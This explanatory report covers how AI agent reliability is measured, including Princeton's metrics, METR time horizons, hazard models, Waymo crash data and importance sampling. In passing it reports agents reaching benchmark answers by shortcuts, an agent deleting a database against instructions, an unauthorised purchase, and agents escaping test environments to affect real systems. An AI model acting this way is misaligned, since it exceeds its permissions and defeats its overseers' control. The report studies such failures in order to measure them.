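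Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks in tau-bench that remained after the audit for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also attempted five rewordings of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations, and did further runs in which tools failed or formats changed. For instance, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and a field called `flight_number` became `flightNumber`.

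GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and some of them change the task. In one printed example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

The final version of the study corrects a serious mistake in the outcome metric. The old formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so a task that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as one that succeeded half the time. The first task now scores 0.36. The researchers also closed three routes to the GAIA answers, according to the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answer, learn the benchmark's name from a file path, or find copies of the answers online. Scores from the early version of the study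 therefore cannot safely be compared with the new ones.

### What two years of models show

The table shows six of the 15 models, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The combined score leaves out safety.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Combined score | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Wording | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 17% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
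| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 47% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Whether the gains look small depends on how they are measured. Between the first and last models in the table, the combined score's shortfall from 1 fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the error rate fell by about three quarters. The first model, Claude 3 Haiku, was also the weakest of the 15, so starting from it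 exaggerates both trends.

Calibration and compliance improved the most, but the agents were still severely overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination got worse on GAIA for some recent models. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest accuracy of all 15 models, but its confidence scores distinguish its successes from its failures barely better than chance.

Outcome consistency remains fairly weak. GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, the same as an agent that succeeds on every task 92% of the time, or one that succeeds on every task 8% of the time. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest accuracy, 12.9%, but ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, because it fails most tasks every time. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between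 runs.

All 15 agents scored higher for repeating the same mix of actions across runs than for repeating the same order. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in planning. Some of it comes from the metrics, because two runs with the same order of actions must also have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats but less well with rewording, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models lost much more accuracy from rewording on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

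The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the study predates Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that consistency may have improved since then, but that exam consists of easy single questions, not agent tasks.

### Inside the combined score

The combined score gives three of the four dimensions equal weight:

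combined score = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics averaged first. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The outcome and resource scores therefore each make up one ninth of the total, while the Brier score makes up a third.

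Claude 3 Haiku has a combined score of 0.69 but failed 83% of its tasks, so the score can't be read as a probability of success. Agents with the same score can also have different strengths. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 0.84, but GPT-5.5 handles rewording better and Gemini gives steadier outcomes. A company that serves the public might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, while one that sends the same instruction every night might prefer Gemini. Rabanser and colleagues do tell users to change the weights and look at the separate metrics.

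The robustness scores are close to the maximum. Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for handling faults, and the test seems too easy to distinguish between them. In the published pseudocode, the test program starts a fault on 20% of tool calls, then itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. There is a 10.5% chance that all three retries fail, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. A task with ten calls has about a 19% chance of containing at least one error.

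Dividing by ordinary accuracy also hides how little a weak agent can do. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a robustness of 0.98 for the model, which completed only 20.5% of the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose very little of its combined score. They report safety separately, as one minus expected severity, and treat any deterioration as a reason for concern in its own right. But expected severity is also an average, so the separate score has the same problem.

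The severity weights make this worse. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so the worst possible violation counts as much as four minor ones. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.98, as one that commits disastrous violations in 2%. GPT-4o rates severity on a ten-point scale. Its instructions place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, under "high", but the researchers count scores in that range as medium.

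There are also too few violations to rank the best models. On the airline tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400. The safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a slightly better safety score of 0.968 for the older model. The published rates are consistent with five violations in 78 runs for GPT-5.5 and four for GPT-5.2, so a single violation may account for the whole difference in compliance.

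GPT-4o's errors as the judge could easily be larger than that. If it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of clean runs, correcting for these errors lowers GPT-5.5's violation rate from 6.4% to about 4%. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which GPT-4o can recognise only by calculating the correct amount itself.

Two choices in the set-up affect the consistency scores. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes one source of variation and may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use. Reasoning models ran at their default settings because they don't offer that option. Since more of the recent models are reasoning models, this may hide some progress. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The same model could score quite differently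 with a scaffold that retries failed calls or checks results.

### Does enough capability make reliability scores redundant?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. One might therefore expect models to become more reliable as they improve, which would make separate reliability metrics unnecessary.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. An agent can also do well when a task is worded as in the benchmark and badly when a user words it differently.

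The dashboard's figures give each side some support. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the combined score is 0.92, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line. A buyer who ranked the agents by accuracy would get nearly the same order as one who used the combined score. But the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and only 0.31 for robustness.

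Predictability follows accuracy so closely partly because of how the score is calculated. An agent that reports 100% confidence on everything gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise the score by solving more tasks without getting any better at judging when it will fail. The researchers wanted the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this score isn't. The other two dimensions do add information beyond accuracy. Two of the agents are about 50% accurate, but one scores 0.67 for outcome consistency and 0.87 for wording, while the other scores 0.55 and 0.96.

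Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument is weaker, because a firm's own work doesn't get harder when a new benchmark appears. If an agent handles 9,999 of the firm's 10,000 requests correctly, the firm has little to gain from measuring consistency. It still needs to know how severe a failure could be, because the agent might delete the database on the remaining request.

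Part of the dispute is about what "reliability" means. Under the engineering definition, the success rate on a user's own tasks is a direct measure of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will face or under what conditions. They call their metrics a working operationalization, not a new definition. Their point holds for agents in general, but an airline can settle all three questions for its own chatbot.

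### Other sets of metrics

Corso and co-authors, the Stanford team that tested more than 500 image models, chose five properties: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on shifted data, resistance to adversarial inputs, calibration, and the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. They also combined these into one score. Unlike the Princeton metrics, the five include plain accuracy and resistance to deliberate attacks, but not severity, which is harder to define for a classifier because it takes no actions. Changes to training seldom improved more than one property, so a developer can raise the combined score by working on whichever is easiest to improve.

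Pan and colleagues keep Princeton's four dimensions and add two, recoverability and governability. Recoverability concerns what happens after a failure. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company loses at most an hour of work if it can restore an hourly backup, but may lose everything if it has no backup. The agent's action is the same in both cases, so a severity score based only on the action would be the same too. Governability concerns whether people stay in control of the agent, for example with a switch that stops it.

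Pan and colleagues also sort failures into four levels, which helps show what a metric misses. They apply these levels to security tests in which agents escaped their test environments. An agent found a way out (a component failure), carried on past the point where it should have stopped (a failure of its operating loop), and affected real systems without permission (a failure of conduct). Oversight of the test environment was also weak (a failure of governance). Metrics of the agent's behaviour cover at most the first three levels, and running the agent more times would not reveal the weak oversight.

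### Do the scores predict failures in use?

Rabanser and colleagues compare their metrics with three real incidents and conclude that testing could have revealed the weakness behind each one before release. For Replit's deleted database, they point to harm severity and to whether the ban on deletion still worked when reworded. They link an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent to compliance and the consistency of its actions. For a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law, they cite calibration and outcome consistency.

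These matches are weak evidence that the metrics can predict failures, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. With twelve metrics to choose from, almost any incident will match at least one. A match can also be doubtful. For example, measuring outcome consistency would have revealed the New York chatbot's problem only if its answers varied.

A proper test would score a group of agents first, then count their failures in use, including failures by agents that never made the news. It would also have to show that the scores predict failures better than accuracy does. Because the scores and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92, 15 agents would probably be too few to tell which predicts better.

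Such a test also needs records that companies seldom publish. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to study causes but decline to calculate failure rates from them, because the reports rarely include how much the system was used. Unless Replit reveals how many jobs its assistant completed safely, nobody can calculate a failure rate from one deleted database and compare it with a reliability score.

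## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

None of Princeton's twelve metrics measures how an agent's success rate changes as its tasks get longer. A firm that has tested an agent on half-hour jobs and now wants to give it a day's work needs to know how much more often it will fail. The best-known measure of this change is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent has a given chance of success. Researchers can estimate the 50% horizon reasonably well, but the 99% horizon is largely guesswork. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from 27 seconds to 14 minutes, depending on which plausible curve researchers use.

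### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon at METR. The method has four steps.

1. Time people on each task. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has tried or nobody has succeeded, a researcher usually estimates the time.
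2. Run the agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person a time t, the curve gives the agent a success rate of 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.
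4. Read off the horizon. For a success rate p, it is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). This equals h at 50% and h × (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%.

Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together, these correspond to a β of about 0.6.

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the agent is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less time. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

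### The latest figures

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours with its task suite are unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

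METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour warning describes the older suite. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information. (The working week is presumably a 50% horizon.)

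These figures apply to work that a program can check. For the same update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

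The fit can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results on short tasks improve. Alexander Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The real results include a few failures on very easy tasks, which make the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more success on long tasks.

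### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. METR adds that the result would depend much more on the choice of method and on broken tasks, such as those with wrong answer keys.

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. One of Barry's tests supports this. The curves predicted results on unseen tasks better when he made all models share the same β than when each model had its own. With a shared β, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. But a firm could know that the 99% horizon doubles every few months and still not know whether it is now 14 minutes or 27 seconds.

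### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate horizons that nobody has measured. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant per minute of human working time. The success rate then halves with every additional h of task length:

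success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is therefore a half-life. The horizon at a success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32h at 80% and about h/70 at 99%.

Reliability would fall as tasks get longer if a task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every step right. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post about the original study, reports a pattern that fits this explanation: agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps.

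Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's first results about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the half-life model puts the 80% horizon at about 5 hours and the 99% horizon at about 14 minutes (960 minutes × 0.0145). The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, so going from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length would take roughly four years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, or less than two years at 3.6 months.

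### Three curves through the same point

A Weibull curve allows the hazard rate to change as the task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The shape parameter κ is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, less than 1 if it falls and more than 1 if it rises. The table compares three curves that all give a 50% success rate at 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
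| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 42 min | 50 s |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | 1 h 35 min | 25 min | 27 s |

The curves differ by a factor of about 3 at 80% and about 30 at 99%, so a 99% horizon depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

More results on short tasks would help only if the time a task takes people were a good guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the relationship between the two take any smooth shape in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 AIs and METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A tiny change in the required success rate could therefore move the horizon from one end of that range to the other. Ord's figure of 14 minutes falls in the middle of the range.

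Errors in the human times also affect the shape of the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value. If some tasks recorded as short are really long, the agent appears to fail short tasks more often than it really does, and the fitted curve is too shallow. He estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating backwards. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon of a Weibull curve from about 11 hours to under 7, but slightly raised the 80% horizon. Those figures imply that κ rises from about 0.5 to 0.66, which would lengthen the 99% horizon from about 8 seconds to about 40. Barry warns against relying on the exact size of the correction.

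### Does the hazard fall, or are some tasks just easier?

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The following month, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ruiqi Zhao recounts both findings in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) but disputes the interpretation.

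A falling hazard would mean that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. An agent with a κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 63% chance of completing the first half of a 16-hour task and, if it succeeds, a 79% chance of completing the second. With a constant hazard and the same horizon, it has a 71% chance in each half.

But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of a test's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The agent succeeds on 98% of the easy two-hour tasks and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 74%. On 16-hour tasks, the rates are 84% and 0.4%, for an average of 42%. A single constant hazard that gave 74% at two hours would give only 9% at 16 hours, so an analyst who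 sees only the averages will think the hazard falls.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao proves that a mix of constant hazards can exactly reproduce METR's logistic curve whenever β is at most 1, that is, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Under a standard model of how difficulty varies between tasks, the same curve is even compatible with a hazard that rises within every task.

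A firm whose work has the same mix of tasks as the test can use the average success rate without knowing which explanation is right. The explanation matters more for deciding how to supervise the agent. If the hazard really falls within a task, the firm should concentrate its checks on the early stages. If instead some tasks are harder than others, it would do better to identify the hard ones and give them to people.

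### What repeated runs and step-level records can settle

Running each task twice gives information that a single success rate does not. Suppose an agent's success rate follows METR's curve with a β of 0.8, and its tasks are at its 50% horizon. Under Ruiqi Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is 33% if the hazard falls within tasks with a shape of 0.8, 36% if it is constant, and 43% if it rises with a shape of 2. The chance is highest with a rising hazard because only a very wide spread of task difficulty can then produce such a shallow overall curve, and with a wide spread, two runs of the same task usually end the same way.

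Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no convincing sign of a falling hazard in any model. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer suite, the main analysis indicated a rising hazard. But when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually timed, the result wasn't clear for any of the ten. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

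The hazard may rise because the agent makes more mistakes as it goes on, or because longer tasks are harder from the first step. Even unlimited repeated runs usually can't separate these explanations. To do that, testers have to record which steps were right and give the agent the same opening steps in a short and a long task.

Ruiqi Zhao tested whether models do the same steps less reliably when the task is longer, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B did each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. Both versions began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, the model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) but in only 573 of 800 long ones (72%). Repeats with new chains gave similar results, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain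 had 96 steps.

For Qwen, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. For the second model, they accounted for about half. When Qwen got steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct answer to step 24 filled in, its error rate returned to about that of a short chain. Breaking up a long job may therefore help, if someone can check the result at each break.

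These experiments used two fairly small open models on one kind of puzzle, without tools. They show that a longer task can make its early steps harder. Whether this happens in week-long programming jobs is unknown, because METR's tasks don't come in matched short and long versions.

### Experiments that report faster decay

In two other experiments from 2026, agents failed on long tasks more often than a constant error rate per step would predict. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. The table shows their average success rate with the simpler scaffold.

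| Human time | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues treat the 30-minute-to-2-hour tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones. If the error rate were constant, the success rate on these longer tasks would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this would be 0.758^4, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. They attribute such gaps to errors that lead to further errors.

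Their full results don't support the general claim, because eight of the ten models did better than this prediction. The fourth power is also too low if task length is measured in human time, since every task in the longer group takes a person at least six times as long as any in the shortest group. With the sixth power, all ten models did better than predicted.

Each length group also contains different tasks, so the comparison mixes length with difficulty. On a metric that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of similar length.

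In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled task length more directly by using synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The nine models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are long out of date. A constant error rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but Mittal also reports that accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

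That drop is weak evidence of a rising hazard, because these agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 3% chance of making one at each step, and every step after an error is also wrong. Its average accuracy would fall from 85% over the first ten steps to 46% over steps 21 to 30, even though the hazard stays at 3%. The error rate at each step among runs with no earlier mistakes would be more informative.

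The clearest sign that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict is in Mittal's tool-use task, where the agent follows a chain of hidden links. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. If the failure rate per link were constant, a 67% success rate at eight links would imply 82% at four and 45% at 16. But the published scores could have come from as few as 15 runs at each length, and another model apparently improved from 7% at four links to 33% at 16.

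Mittal's projections for real workloads are harder to accept, because they give a 42% success rate for eight-step tasks with an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The 42% figure may be an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. If so, it is another example of a mixture whose success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if every step had the same reliability.

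The experiments also seem to disagree about whether longer inputs reduce reliability. Mittal found that success fell more steeply when agents saw only a shortened history, and attributes the decline to the number of steps. In Ruiqi Zhao's arithmetic tests on Qwen, longer inputs caused most of the decline and asking for more steps caused little. These results are compatible if the shortened history left out work that the agent still needed, while the extra numbers in Zhao's lists were irrelevant to the early steps. If so, a developer shortening an agent's input would have to remove only what the agent no longer needs, which is difficult to judge in the middle of a long task.

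## Estimating the rate of rare failures

An agent has many chances to fail during a long task, and a popular product has many more across all its users. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. A tester who samples 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous advice. If the assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, it gives dangerous advice about ten times a day. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three in 10,000, or 3,000 dangerous conversations a day.

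An assessor who lacks data can wait for real use to supply it, as is now happening with driverless cars, or make an assumption instead.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a demand and applied the zero-failure bound:

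n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance without a death. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate is no higher than theirs.

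*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to confirm a 20% improvement in the death rate. The paper criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters most for a car that is far safer than human drivers. By an exact calculation, one death in 435 million miles would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the human one.

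### What 271 million driverless miles show

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the crash reductions it has published.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
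| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Rear-end collision with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the gap between the fleet and human drivers is too wide for chance to explain. The fleet's expected number of crashes could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had.

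About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them when it compares all injuries. Without this adjustment, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Other studies found similar results over shorter distances. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. The most useful check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. It used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. These include many scrapes that no human driver would report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether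 a reasonable person would have called the police.

Driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty, leaving fewer people to hurt. But empty cars don't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

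There is less evidence for individual cities and crash types. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and their Austin figure is based on two crashes. They counted three collisions with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's larger dataset has since shown that the rate is lower, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists compared with an expected 65.

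Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says the same, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately from those that cause serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having none.

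At the human rate in that study, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. To show an improvement with 95% confidence, Waymo could have been involved in at most one. Even a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers has a one in three chance of two or more, so the test could easily miss a large improvement. (The human rate here is about twice RAND's, because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city streets.)

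These results also don't apply to motorways, where Waymo had too few miles to compare, or to snow, which is rare in its cities. They don't show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. They are also weak evidence about other companies' cars. NHTSA requires crash reports but not mileage, so its figures alone can't give a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage, but its competitors publish little or none.

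An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that it matters where risk is concentrated, as well as how high the overall rate is. US investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. If the cars were unusually dangerous near schools, a 95% reduction in serious crashes elsewhere could easily hide this in the average.

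### Importance sampling

Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles because most miles are uneventful. In a simulator, a tester can use importance sampling, which means making dangerous situations more common and then correcting the estimated failure rate for their increased frequency.

The tester draws demands from a distribution Q that favours trouble, instead of from the operational profile P. Each failure then counts in proportion to how common its demand x is in real use compared with the test:

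p ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the tests that failed

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian 10% of the time. The collision rate from this hazard is one in 100,000 drives. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary simulated drives has a 90% chance of seeing no collision.

The tester instead puts the pedestrian into half of the 10,000 drives, and about 500 end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing that by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 56 million drives to be as precise.

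The estimate is precise only for the hazard the tester chose. In the other 5,000 drives, nobody steps out. Such drives are about twice as common in real use as in the test, so each has a weight of about 2. A single crash among them would add one in 5,000 to the estimate, 20 times the collision rate from the pedestrians. Even if there is no such crash, the 5,000 drives rule out only crash rates above about one in 1,700.

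Importance sampling therefore makes up for missing data by assuming that the tester knows which situations cause failures and how often they arise. Testers can check the frequencies fairly easily against records from real cars. If the records show that pedestrians step out on one drive in 2,000, the estimate is five times too low. To check whether they have chosen the right situations, testers can repeat the estimate with a different set of hazards and see whether the result changes, but a hazard that nobody thought of will be missing from every version. They also need to compare the simulator with real driving, because reweighting can't correct for simulated pedestrians who move unrealistically.

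Importance sampling is easier with language models in one respect, because a tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the probability of any answer exactly. The tester can change the prompt so that the model often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the changed one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suggest the method as a more efficient way to measure very small probabilities, but leave it to later work. The estimate would still be too low if the changed prompt rarely produced some kinds of harmful answer that the original can produce.

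### Conservative Bayesian inference

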